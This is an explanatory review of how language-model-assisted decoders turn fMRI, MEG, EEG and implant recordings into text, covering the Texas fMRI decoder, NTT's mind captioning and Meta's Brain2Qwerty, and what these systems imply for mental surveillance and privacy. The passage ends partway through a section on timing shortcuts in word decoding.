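# AI Decoding of Brain Activity as a Surveillance Technology, and the Laws That Govern It

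## How brain activity is turned into text, and what surveillance would require

Neural decoding means inferring what a person perceives, intends or says silently from a recording of their brain activity. Scientists have recorded brain activity for about a century, but the software that interprets it has changed greatly in the past few years. Researchers now combine the recordings with language models, AI systems trained to predict text, and some of these combinations produce readable sentences. Most groups building these systems want to restore speech to people who have lost it through a stroke or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Sankaran and Chiong (2026) note in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* that existing communication aids deliver fewer than 15 words a minute, compared with 150 to 200 in fluent speech.

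The same research alarms people because a machine that can recover words from the brain of a willing patient might also recover them from a suspect, an employee or a customer. Police and employers already record brain activity, though with much cruder tools than the best laboratories have, and legislators in Chile, California and elsewhere have begun to write rules for the resulting data. How justified the fear is depends on the machine, what the person was doing during the recording, and how much of the text came from the brain.

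### What the machines record

Nerve cells signal to one another electrically, and each recording method picks up either that electrical activity or one of its side effects. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheap and wearable, but it records the mixed signals of very many cells, and eye and muscle movements add noise. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields that this electrical activity produces. It locates activity better than EEG does, but it needs an elaborate installation, usually with magnetic shielding. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which changes in parts of the brain that have been active, and the person has to lie still inside a scanner. Implants are electrodes that a surgeon places on the surface of the brain or in its tissue. Within the tissue, the finest electrodes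 can pick up single cells.

The table below draws its gradings of cost and portability from Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians.

| Method | What it measures | Delay | Cost | Portable | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Milliseconds | Low | Yes | No |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Milliseconds | High | No | No |
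| fMRI | Oxygen in the blood | Response peaks after 3 to 6 seconds | High | No | No |
| Implant | Voltage on or in the brain | Milliseconds | High | Yes | Yes |

In a typical fMRI experiment, the scanner takes one image of the brain every two seconds, enough time for five to seven words at normal speaking speed. The blood's response to each word overlaps with its response to the next. Faster scanning would not remove this problem, because the blood responds slowly. An fMRI decoder is therefore better suited to recovering the gist of a passage than its exact wording.

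EEG and MEG are fast enough to follow single words, but their signals are weak. Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of implants at roughly 100 times that of scalp EEG. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025) reports a decoder that used EEG and MEG to pick the right word out of 50 in 20% of cases, compared with 2% for guessing and 39.5% for an earlier decoder that used an electrode implanted in the motor cortex. The two decoders are only loosely comparable, because the non-invasive one decoded words that people perceived rather than words they tried to produce, and the researchers gave it the time at which each word appeared. Accuracy rose quickly when they averaged many responses to the same word, which suggests that noise is the main obstacle. Averaging would be of little use for surveillance, because an eavesdropper cannot make someone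 repeat a private thought.

Surgical implants give the clearest signal, and EEG headsets, which an employer could hand out to staff, give the poorest. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste (2025) point out in *Mental privacy* that implants fall under medical regulation because they need surgery, while EEG headsets are entering "an essentially unregulated consumer marketplace".

### From a recording to a sentence

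Nearly all decoders use the same basic procedure, which Mecacci and Haselager (2017) describe in general terms in *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*. Researchers first record a person's brain activity while the person listens to a known story, or reads or tries to say a sentence shown on a screen. This gives them pairs of brain activity and text. A machine-learning program then finds regularities in the pairs and uses them to map brain activity to speech sounds, letters, or something closer to meaning, depending on the design. To test the mapping, the researchers apply it to new recordings and compare the output with what the person heard, read, or tried to say. The test is fair only if the training data did not include the new sentences.

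The mapping rarely settles on one answer. It yields a spread of possibilities, some likelier than others, and a language model helps to choose among them. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (2022), which describes an implant for spelling out sentences, gives the rule explicitly. For every candidate sentence *s* the decoder computes, in slightly simplified notation,

score(*s*) = P(*s* given the brain signal) × P(*s* in ordinary language)^α × (length of *s*)^β

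and outputs the sentence with the highest score. The first factor comes from the recording. The second comes from a language model, in this case a simple one that estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it. The exponent α sets how much weight the language model gets, and β adjusts for sentence length. Other systems, among them the Texas decoder for stories heard in an fMRI scanner, use an encoding model, which predicts the brain response that a given stretch of language would produce. The language model proposes continuations, and the decoder keeps those whose predicted response best fits the recording.

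The language model can fill in words missing from the recording, but it can also replace a correct word with a wrong one. Suppose a person silently says "I left my keys at work". The recording gives good evidence for "left" and "keys" but none for "I", "my" and "at". The language model easily fills in those three words because few others would fit. For the last word, the recording favours "work" (probability 0.5) over "home" (0.3), but the language model favours "home" (0.6) over "work" (0.2). Leaving the two exponents aside, the combined score is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "home" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "work", so the decoder prints "I left my keys at home".

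The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words in the true sentence. The example has one wrong word out of six, so the rate is 1/6, or about 17%. Without the language model, the output would have been "left keys work", with three words missing and a rate of 50%. The language model cut the error rate by two thirds but gave the wrong location for the keys. Three of the five correct words did not come from the recording, and someone who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which three. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the company Uploading Inc, lists an MEG decoder with a rate of 192.5%.

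Researchers can check how much the brain contributes by feeding the decoder random noise, or a recording from a different moment, and seeing whether the text gets worse. If it doesn't, the text is coming from the language model rather than the brain recording. A strong language model can be a legitimate part of a decoder, and it greatly helps a patient who wants to be understood. An interrogator has more reason to worry, because the model may add plausible filler to a statement attributed to a suspect.

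Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, compares decoding to a trained reader making out unfamiliar handwriting. Every decoder infers the most probable content of a thought from patterns learned earlier, rather than extracting the thought directly. He adds that this does not make decoding harmless, because reading someone's diary also takes interpretation and is still a violation.

### Heard, attempted and silent speech

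Reports of "mind reading" often treat decoding different kinds of speech as the same task. Perceived speech is language that a person hears or reads. Attempted speech is an effort to speak aloud, even if paralysis prevents any sound. Inner speech is saying words silently, without trying to move the mouth. In experiments, researchers almost always give participants the word or sentence to say inwardly. Spontaneous inner speech is the unprompted talk in a person's head, and it is what most people have in mind when they worry about surveillance.

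Decoders do much worse on inner speech than on words heard or said aloud. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a decoder had to tell two words apart, using electrodes on the surface of five people's brains. It was right 89% of the time for words the participants heard, 86% for words they said aloud and 58% for words they said inwardly, where chance would be 50%. Newer implants have narrowed this gap. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that inner speech produces patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker.

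Spontaneous inner speech is also hard to decode because there is no transcript of an unprompted thought to train a decoder on or score it against. Better electrodes alone will not solve this. Yang and colleagues hold that a claim to decode self-generated language must be tested on content that the person chose, that the decoder had no access to, and that someone can later check against what the person meant. They also note that inner speech varies a good deal and can be highly condensed, so silently rehearsed full sentences represent only part of it. A high score on sentences that a volunteer heard or copied is therefore weak evidence that a decoder can read private thought.

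The surveillance risk also depends on which part of the brain supplies the signal. Sankaran and Chiong contrast two strategies. One reads the motor cortex, where activity directs the tongue, lips, jaw and larynx and is strong mainly when a person tries to speak. The other reads the widely spread network that handles meaning. The concept *woman* should look much the same in this network whether a bilingual speaker is using English or Chinese, and the network is active whether the person is talking, watching a film or thinking privately. A decoder of meaning is the greater worry for surveillance because it could in principle carry over from one of these activities to another, though for now it is less accurate than a motor decoder. Sankaran and Chiong do not treat the motor strategy as safe, because evidence that inner speech leaves traces in the motor cortex has blurred the apparent boundary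 between attempted and inner speech.

### Reading thoughts and inferring states

Surveillance does not have to involve words. Ienca distinguishes two senses of mental privacy. The narrow sense concerns what someone is thinking, feeling, intending, remembering or perceiving at a given moment. All speech decoders raise privacy concerns in this sense, however well they work. The broad sense concerns statistical inferences from brain data about a person's traits, risks or condition, such as a tendency to depression, early signs of neurological illness, or level of fatigue or attention. An EEG pattern associated with depression reveals something intimate about a person without decoding their thoughts.

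In Ienca's view, decoding content is objectionable largely regardless of how the result is used, because it exposes something the person was entitled to keep private. An inferred trait causes harm later, when an insurer or employer uses it to price, sort or exclude people. One device can both decode content and reveal traits. For example, a speech implant that decodes only deliberate attempts to talk could, over months, provide a record of how a patient's disease is progressing.

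The two categories are not clearly separated. Ienca puts fatigue in the broad category and feelings in the narrow one, though both are passing conditions, so a headset sold to detect both stress and tiredness would fall into both. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of inference are at very different stages of development. Sentence decoding is still mostly limited to laboratories and clinical trials, whereas companies already sell headsets that estimate focus and fatigue, including for use at work.

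Such estimates can cause harm even when they are wrong. Chandler (2025) observes in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* that mental privacy may be at risk if brain data do support conclusions about the mind, and also if people only believe they do and make decisions on that basis.

### Five questions for every case

Mecacci and Haselager proposed judging any brain-reading method by its accuracy, its reliability across people and over time, the relevance of what it reveals, and how easily someone could use it secretly or by force. The five questions below largely overlap with these criteria but focus more on who holds the equipment and on the training that modern decoders need.

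1. Who controls the recording equipment? Nobody can put a person in an fMRI scanner unnoticed. A headset bought for games or meditation is another matter, since whoever receives its data may extract more from them than the wearer agreed to.

2. How much training data must come from this particular person? Brains differ, and a mapping fitted to one often transfers poorly to another. Yang and colleagues describe an implant user who reached a word error rate of 0.44% with a 50-word vocabulary after 30 minutes of copying sentences, and 9.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary after a further 1.4 hours. At the other extreme, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste cite a scalp EEG study that used 175 hours of recordings to identify almost half of 512 spoken phrases.

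3. Must the person cooperate? Mecacci and Haselager list several ways to spoil a reading. Moving the muscles floods the recording with noise, though an examiner would probably notice. Letting the mind wander, or quietly doing a different mental task, is harder to detect. A person can also sabotage the training stage, when researchers often have only the participant's word for what he or she was thinking.

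4. What does the decoder recover? It may be exact words, the gist of a passage, a choice from a fixed list, or a state such as drowsiness. A system that chooses among ten known phrases cannot reveal an eleventh, and one that recovers gist may lose a name or the word "not".

5. How often is it wrong, and in which direction? An accuracy figure means little without the score that guessing would achieve, and experiments can mislead. In one EEG study of five imagined words, a decoder recognised 45.5% when the participants imagined each word in a separate block, then fell to chance when the order was mixed; it had probably picked up the time of recording instead of the word. For a court, a false accusation also weighs more than a missed one. Mecacci and Haselager discuss an fMRI test for paedophilia that classified 95% of its subjects correctly and accused nobody falsely. All the paedophiles in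 that study had admitted their preference and cooperated fully, and the two authors expect the test to do considerably worse on people who are trying to hide it.

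## The Texas fMRI decoder that recovers the gist of a story

In May 2023 Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth of the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turns fMRI recordings into running text. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2022) had presented an early version in *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, where they pointed out that previous decoders that worked without surgery could only pick out a letter, word or phrase from a small set. The team tested the decoder on people who had supplied none of its training data and on people who were trying to resist it. It did badly in both cases, and the team concluded that decoding needs the person's cooperation. Later experiments, including some by Tang and Huth, have undermined part of that conclusion.

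### Training and search

The recordings came from three members of the laboratory, according to *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary by NIH, the US health agency that helped fund the work. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* reports that each person spent 16 hours in the scanner over 15 sessions, lying still and listening to podcasts and radio programmes such as *The Moth Radio Hour*. The team then built a separate decoder for each person.

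The main component is the encoding model, which works from words to brain response. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes of tissue a few millimetres wide. GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018, converts each stretch of a story into a list of numbers representing the words in their context. Linear regression then finds, for every voxel, the weights that best turn these numbers into the response the scanner recorded. Because the blood reacts late, the prediction for one scan draws on words from several earlier scans:

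predicted response of voxel *v* at scan *t* = w₁·x(*t* − 1) + w₂·x(*t* − 2) + …

Here x(*t* − 1) is the list of numbers for the words heard one scan earlier, and w₁ holds voxel *v*'s weights for those numbers. Most voxels carry little information about language. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the decoder at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and kept the 10,000 voxels, out of roughly 100,000, that the model predicted best.

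The program decodes a new recording by building up a text word by word. GPT-1 lists the words likely to follow each candidate text, and the encoding model predicts the brain response to each extended candidate. The program keeps the candidates whose predicted responses are closest to the recording, then repeats the process. Like the formula for the spelling implant, this method weighs fit to the recording, which comes from the encoding model, against likelihood in ordinary language, which comes from GPT-1. GPT-1's lists also spare the program from trying every possible sentence, but a word that GPT-1 never lists cannot appear in the output, however strongly the brain responded to it. The Santa Cruz version chose from a vocabulary of 4,668 words, which leaves out most names of people and places.

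### Why the output is a paraphrase

Because the blood responds so slowly, a single image can mix the responses to as many as 20 words. The program predicts similar mixtures for sentences with similar meanings, so the recording does little to distinguish between them, and GPT-1 largely determines the wording.

One participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet". The decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet", an example NIH quotes. This keeps the main point, but only the last word matches. Six words are wrong and three are extra, compared with seven words in the original sentence, so the word error rate is 9/7, or 129%. Rates over whole stories were lower. In reading notes on the preprint, Matuschak records 92% to 94% and calls the figures misleading because the decoder aims at the gist. Suvakovic and colleagues also give about 92% for the original decoder,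 but their own version's rate exceeded 100% on three other stories.

The high error rate still matters for anyone who wants to use the text as evidence. In the example, "I" became "she". Scientific American reports that the decoder has trouble with pronouns and cannot recover proper nouns. It therefore loses who did something, to whom and where, which an investigator would often want to know.

The researchers measured how well the decoder recovered meaning using scores that compare the content of texts. The decoder did better than chance at 72% to 82% of the time points in the stories. These percentages show how often the test detected a relation between the output and what the person was hearing, not how accurate the output was. Nothing in the decoded text distinguishes the good stretches from the bad ones.

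Tang and colleagues could also decode language separately from several networks in each hemisphere. The information is therefore spread widely and partly duplicated, so a decoder does not depend on one small "language centre".

### Imagined stories and silent films

The team next asked the participants to imagine telling a one-minute story. The decoder, trained only on heard speech, was less accurate on imagined speech but still better than chance. The researchers could tell from its output which of five stories a participant was imagining. This is much easier than recovering an unknown thought, because the researchers knew all five stories and the participants were narrating them deliberately and in full.

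In another test, participants watched short animated films with no sound or words, and the podcast-trained decoder produced rough descriptions of the events. Huth found this more surprising than the imagined speech, and told reporters, "I think we are decoding something that is deeper than language". The result supports Sankaran and Chiong's concern that decoders of meaning can carry over from one mental activity to another.

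The decoder's output depends heavily on attention. When participants heard several people speaking at once and attended to a different speaker on each repeat, the decoder reconstructed what that speaker said, and much less of what the others said.

### The tests of cooperation and resistance

For the first privacy test, Tang and colleagues trained decoders on other people's brain recordings and applied them to a participant whose recordings were not used in training. These decoders performed "substantially worse" than decoders trained on the participant's own data. NIH put it more strongly, writing that a decoder trained on one person "cannot decode data from a different person". The team took the result to suggest that nobody can train a decoder without the person's cooperation. That conclusion assumes both that the training data must come from the target and that the target can refuse to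 provide it. The experiment tested only the first assumption, and only with the methods then available.

In the second test, people who already had a working decoder listened to a story while they silently named and imagined animals or told themselves a different story. The decoder "just kind of fell apart entirely," Huth told Scientific American, and could no longer reproduce the story they were hearing.

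This is good evidence that a willing listener can block a story, but weaker evidence that a suspect could block questioning. The volunteers knew when to begin and which technique to use, and they had nothing to hide. Keeping a memory out of mind when someone asks about it also differs from ignoring a story played through headphones, because the question may bring the memory to mind. If the testing is coerced, as it may be for suspects, an examiner who sees gibberish will know that the person is resisting. Resisting has no consequences for a volunteer in a laboratory, but it could for a suspect.

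### Moving a decoder to another person

Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, soon made the first barrier much lower by finding a way to adapt an existing decoder to a new brain. They again worked with three people, treating each in turn as the newcomer and the other two as references. Each reference had listened to 10 hours of stories, enough to train a full decoder.

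The newcomer and the references then heard the same stories or watched the same silent films in the scanner. Tang and Huth used these recordings to train a converter, a set of linear models that predicts the activity of each voxel in a reference brain from activity in the newcomer's brain. When the newcomer later heard an unfamiliar story, the converter estimated how the reference brain would have responded, and the reference decoder turned that estimate into text. Combining the predictions from both references made the result less dependent on the quirks of either.

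Tang and Huth measured similarity of meaning in standard deviations above chance, averaged over the test story:

| Decoder | Scanning needed from the newcomer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the newcomer's own data | 10 hours of stories | 15.3 |
| Transferred, using stories | 70 minutes | 9.2 |
| Transferred, using silent films | 70 minutes | 8.3 |

The transferred decoders therefore lost 40% and 46% of the margin over chance, but they still did better than decoders trained from scratch on the same small amount of the newcomer's data. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts*, reporting on the 2025 journal version, describes the gap as slight, but the conference figures do not support that description. In the article's example, a speaker in the test story says that she is a waitress in an ice cream parlour and does not want to stay there. The decoder adapted with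 films produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed by a line about taking orders.

The method has since worked on people from outside the laboratory. *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke* (Tang, Millanski and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two people whose strokes had caused aphasia, a language disorder. One had severe difficulty speaking and understanding speech. Each watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories in the scanner. Decoders transferred from other people then recovered the gist of new films and stories.

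*Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025), an article from the Texas university, states that the improved system works only with willing participants, and that the results are unusable if they later think of other things. Tang and Huth likewise write that a new participant must cooperate while the scanner records the matching data. But that cooperation now consists of lying still and watching cartoons for 70 minutes, and the person need not know that anyone plans to decode language. A volunteer in a study of vision could supply all that a language decoder needs. Tang and Huth acknowledge that if films can prepare a decoder for words, people can no longer tell from what they are asked to watch what someone will be able to extract.

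### Describing videos from memory

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) moved further away from language. Horikawa, who works for the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, scanned six people for about 17 hours each while they watched short silent video clips and later pictured some of the clips from memory. The aim was to produce a sentence describing what they saw or remembered.

Online workers had written 20 captions for each of 2,180 clips, and a language model converted the captions into lists of numbers. Horikawa then trained a linear model to predict these numbers directly from brain activity, the reverse of the Texas method. The program began each description with a meaningless placeholder. In each round, a second language model replaced or inserted words, and the program kept the versions whose numbers were closest to those predicted from the brain. After 100 rounds, the result was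 a readable sentence.

Horikawa tested the method on 72 clips kept out of the training data. He compared each description with the captions of the correct clip and 99 others. The correct clip ranked first about 50% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. For remembered clips, the best participants reached nearly 40%, but results varied widely between people. A vague or partly wrong description could still count as a success, because it only had to match the correct clip better than the other 99.

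Shuffling the words of a description made it harder to match to its clip, which suggests that the decoder recovered something about who was doing what, not just which objects were present. Leaving out the brain's language areas hardly affected accuracy for viewed clips. The participants were native Japanese speakers, and the output was in English. A decoder can evidently describe a scene without the person putting it into words, and Horikawa warns that such methods could reveal thoughts before people decide to express them.

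The remembered clips were very different from spontaneous memories, because participants had already watched each one several times and practised linking it to a written description. In the scanner they read that description, closed their eyes and tried to replay the clip. Horikawa checked whether the decoder was picking up the reading instead of the memory. While participants were only reading and preparing, accuracy was close to chance for most of them, so the results probably came mostly from mental imagery. The main scores came from averaging five repetitions, but a single attempt also gave usable results. That matters more for surveillance, since a passing thought may never recur.

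Horikawa calls the method an interpretive interface, not a literal reconstruction of mental content. The captions described visible things, so the output contains little about emotion. Because the clips showed mostly ordinary scenes, he cannot rule out that the method is biased towards common events. A decoder with that bias might describe a man biting a dog as a dog biting a man. Investigators often need to establish unusual events, so they would have particular reason to distrust it.

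### Decoding people who supplied no training data

Scientists disagreed early on about whether decoders would keep needing so much data from each person. In Scientific American, Martin Schrimpf, a neuroscientist at the Swiss institute EPFL, guessed that the need would shrink as researchers found what brains have in common. Huth expected the opposite, because more accurate models would be more detailed and so need closer fitting to the individual.

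Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, reported results that support Huth. They used recordings from eight people listening to stories and tested whether a decoder could pick out the passage a person had just heard from about 2,000. For three people with 13.5 hours of training data each, the right passage was among the decoder's top ten choices 27% of the time on average. For the other five, with about four hours each, it was 6%. Accuracy was still rising at 13.5 hours. Pooling all eight people's data did not help, though the researchers said it might with a much larger group.

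Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, used four public datasets to assemble a much larger group of 227 people who had listened to or read Chinese, English or French. Their program, SemDecoder, maps each person's brain activity into one shared space of meanings, and a multilingual language model then proposes words that fit. It outscored the Texas method on every measure in every dataset where they compared the two. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Texas method, which was built around many hours of data per person, because most of these participants had heard only *The Little Prince*, a short book.

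More important for surveillance, Guo and colleagues tested decoders on people who had contributed no training data. They trained a program on scans of Chinese listeners hearing *The Little Prince*, then applied it to scans of 97 French speakers who had heard twelve passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, each about 18 seconds long. The program ranked the twelve passages by how well they matched each scan, and it did better than an untrained version of the same network even though the listeners, language and book had all changed. The French speakers had volunteered for an open dataset on language aptitude.

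So the claim that a decoder cannot work on a stranger now needs qualification. But Guo and colleagues' result with the *Alice* recordings is modest. Ranking twelve known passages is much easier than writing out an unknown one, and with 97 listeners even a small advantage can be statistically reliable. They also generated text for people outside the training group, and it was closer to the original than text produced without brain data. But in that test the training and test passages came from the same book, so a decoder that had learned only the book's usual subjects could also beat random text.

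Other work from 2026 gives reasons for caution. Suvakovic and colleagues connected brain recordings to Llama 3.2, a newer language model than GPT-1, and had the system pick the next word of a story from 100 candidates. It chose correctly 43% of the time, but did equally well when they replaced the brain data with zeros. The version they used was small by current standards, so stronger models might behave differently, but a better language model can raise a score without any help from the brain data. *MindAlign* (2026) presents a decoder for the inner speech that a picture evokes. The decoder receives the picture along with the scan, and each person needs a separately trained model. Because a picture already narrows down what someone is likely to say about it, success on this task would not show that the decoder can read unprompted thoughts.

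### Which barriers are physical

Blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, and better software can't change that. Decoding from fMRI will therefore remain unreliable for exact quotations, and probably for many names and small words. The general subject of a thought is much less protected, because it changes slowly enough for the scanner to follow.

The scanner is a second physical barrier because it fills a room and costs millions of dollars. Huth's team hopes to adapt its methods to wearable caps. One candidate, functional near-infrared spectroscopy, shines light through the scalp to measure oxygen in the blood. It would not need the large machine, but its signal is also slow. The other candidate, EEG, has a faster signal, but it is noisy.

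The methods available in 2023 needed many hours of data from each person, but newer ones can work with less. That year, a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre cited the three participants and the 16 hours of listening as reasons not to worry yet about scanners detecting thoughts. Now 70 minutes of silent film can replace most of those hours if the goal is a rough paraphrase, and choosing among a few known passages may require no training session with a new person. Accuracy still improves with more personal data, so a person who refuses to supply any gains some protection, but less than the 2023 tests suggested.

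Mental resistance fits neither category. A better decoder would not necessarily defeat it, because if someone fills their mind with animals, even a perfect decoder of their attention would print a list of animals. How well resistance works depends on whether the person knows that decoding is under way, can keep up the effort, and can safely be seen resisting. A volunteer who agreed to a film study has no chance to resist if someone decodes the scans years later.

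## Meta's decoding of typed sentences, and the dispute over EEG results

The Texas decoder produces a paraphrase because blood flow lags behind the words. EEG and MEG have no such delay, so in principle they could recover exact wording. Researchers at Meta have come closest, using MEG to decode sentences as people type them. The evidence for EEG is much weaker. In several well-known EEG systems, the text came mostly from the language model, and in 2026 researchers found that much of the accuracy of a prominent MEG result also came from something other than brain activity.

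### Brain2Qwerty, version 1

Meta calls its system Brain2Qwerty, after the standard keyboard layout. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, tested the first version on 35 healthy Spanish speakers, 20 with EEG and 20 with MEG (five people did both). A screen showed a sentence of five to eight words, one word at a time. After a 1.5-second pause, the participant typed the sentence from memory without seeing the letters appear. Each person worked through a set of 128 sentences and was recorded for a little under an hour.

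The decoder's first neural network predicts each key from half a second of recording around the key press. A second network revises the predictions using the rest of the sentence. Finally, a simple language model trained on letter sequences from the Spanish Wikipedia corrects the spelling.

The team measured the character error rate, which is calculated like the word error rate but counts letters and spaces. It averaged 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. Individual MEG participants' rates ranged from 19% to 45%, all lower than the best EEG participant's 61%. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives slightly lower averages, 29% and 65%, for the version later published in *Nature Neuroscience*. Alexander Huth of the Texas group called the work "a real step in decoding" in Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written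 speech*.

The language model sometimes corrected participants' typing errors. One participant typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis" instead of "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks), and the decoder produced the correct sentence. This is useful in a communication aid, but a system that turns odd strings into common words will also change odd strings that the person intended, such as a surname or a code word. Before the language model's corrections, the character error rate was 68% for words that were missing from the training sentences.

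### Version 2

In June 2026, Zhang, Levy and colleagues presented a second version, for MEG only, in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. They recorded nine healthy volunteers for ten hours each, who typed about 22,000 sentences in total. This time, the participants heard each sentence, paused, and typed it, again without seeing the text.

*Text Without Typing*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes three stages:

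1. An encoder turns the recording into a string of characters.
2. An "aligner" groups the encoder's output into words, using the spaces it has predicted, and converts each group into the kind of number list that a language model uses to represent a word.
3. Qwen3-4B, a language model that the team had trained further on the brain data, takes the characters and the word representations and writes a sentence.

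The average word error rate was 39%, and the best participant's was 22%. The Decoder compares the full system with the encoder alone, and with the encoder plus the simpler language model of version 1:

| Output | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder and the version 1 language model | 43% | 26% |
| Full version 2 system | 39% | 31% |

The large language model improves word accuracy but increases letter errors. When the brain signal is poor, it still writes a fluent sentence, which may have nothing to do with the original. For the participant with the worst results, "cars are not allowed on this road" became "had she not fallen down the stairs". The raw encoder would have produced a visibly garbled string that a reader would have known to distrust. *Myovox* (2026), a paper on reading speech from the muscles of the face, cites Meta's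 conclusion that encoder quality largely determines the final result, and adds that a language model on top of a weak encoder gains only a few points.

For the best participant, Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports that more than half of the decoded sentences had at most one wrong word. The Decoder puts that figure at 47% and reports that 28% of sentences were perfect.

Training the system on all nine people together, rather than on one person at a time, cut the median word error rate from 66.5% to 47.8%. Because 47.8% is well above the 39% average, the comparison is better evidence for the size of the gain than for the system's final accuracy. The result differs from the fMRI work of Jalouzot and colleagues, who gained nothing by pooling data from eight people. It doesn't mean that the system works on strangers, because all nine people had supplied ten hours of their own typing.

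Reports conflict on whether version 2 works in real time. Meta's announcement describes it as "capable of real-time sentence decoding". The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) denies this, and adds that the system must know exactly when the user presses each key. The second point is true of version 1 only. Version 2 takes a continuous stretch of signal and locates the characters without being given the keystroke times, which The Decoder describes as an incomplete step towards live use. Zhang, Levy and colleagues apply "real-time" to the MEG recordings, which are the system's input. So version 2 most likely produces no text while the person is still typing. This matters a great deal to a patient in conversation but very little for surveillance, since anyone who holds a recording can decode it afterwards.

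### Why typing is not private thought

Both versions rely mainly on the brain's control of the fingers. In the first study, the decoder's wrong guesses tended to be near the right key on the keyboard. A program that sorted the first network's internal representations of the keys into two groups separated the left hand's keys from the right hand's. The signal that distinguished the hands was strongest about 40 milliseconds after the key press, when the movement was already under way. Lévy and colleagues conclude that the decoder depends primarily on movement, but they also see signs of higher-level processes, because it did worse on mistyped letters, around which people had slowed down.

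The researchers had also given the participants every sentence, and the participants had chosen to type them. Anyone who wanted the text could have recorded it from the keyboard without errors. The decoder should get little usable signal from a person who only thinks a sentence without typing it, and Meta's team has so far reported results only for real typing.

However, decoding may not require actual movement. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* describes two people with paralysis who had electrodes implanted in the motor cortex and typed by attempting finger movements. The accompanying dataset lists a word error rate of 1.6% at 22 words a minute. But attempting a movement is still a deliberate act, which the person can stop.

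### EEG-to-text and the missing brain

In December 2023 the University of Technology Sydney promoted an EEG cap and decoder, called BrainGPT, as a portable way to turn silent thoughts into text. *DeWave* (2023) describes the model behind it. The "thoughts" were printed sentences that people were reading. In one version of the task, the researchers used eye tracking to match each piece of EEG to the word the reader was looking at. In a harder version, they gave the model the raw EEG without this matching.

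The larger problem was the scoring. A language model writes one word at a time, based on the words before it. During training, researchers usually supply the correct earlier words even where the model guessed wrongly, a practice called teacher forcing. If they also do this in the test, the decoder receives most of the answer. Suppose someone reads "The film won the award for best picture". By the last step, the model has been given "The film won the award for best" and could easily guess "picture" without any brain data. Outside the laboratory, nobody could supply those earlier words, because they are what the decoder is supposed to find. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) points out that DeWave's published scores came from a test of this kind.

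*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) trained models of this type on either EEG or random numbers, then tested them on either EEG or random numbers. The scores were similar in all four combinations. A model trained only on random numbers cannot have learned anything about the brain, so the similar scores suggest that the models trained on EEG had not learned much about it either. Teacher forcing at least tripled the scores. Without it, the models' output often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading.

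Two years later, *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* still concludes that such models generate nothing useful without teacher forcing. This shows only that these systems had not extracted enough information from EEG to write sentences; the signals may still contain information about language. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists the checks that would settle whether a new system decodes language from EEG: comparing its results with those from random noise, having it write without being given the correct earlier words, and showing that its advantage over noise is statistically reliable.

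A decoder's score can also be inflated if it is tested on sentences it met in training. In many datasets, different people read or hear the same sentences. If researchers divide the recordings at random, a test sentence may also appear in the training data with another person's brain activity, so the decoder only has to recognise it. Yang and colleagues describe this weakness in some MEG-to-text research, and note that keeping an entire story out of training forces the decoder to recover new content when tested on it. Lévy and colleagues guarded against the problem by keeping each sentence, and any that closely resembled it, together in either the training data or the test data.

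### Words given away by their timing

Timing can reveal a word even when the test sentences are new. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) re-examined the method of another Meta project, *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*. That project's decoder put the right word among its ten best guesses out of 250 in up to 37% of cases. The method takes three seconds of recording from the start of each word and gives a neural network all the segments from a sentence together. People say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring segments contain much of the same signal, shifted by the time between the two words. The network can use this shift to estimate roughly how long each word lasted, and a very short word is more likely to be "the" than "morning".

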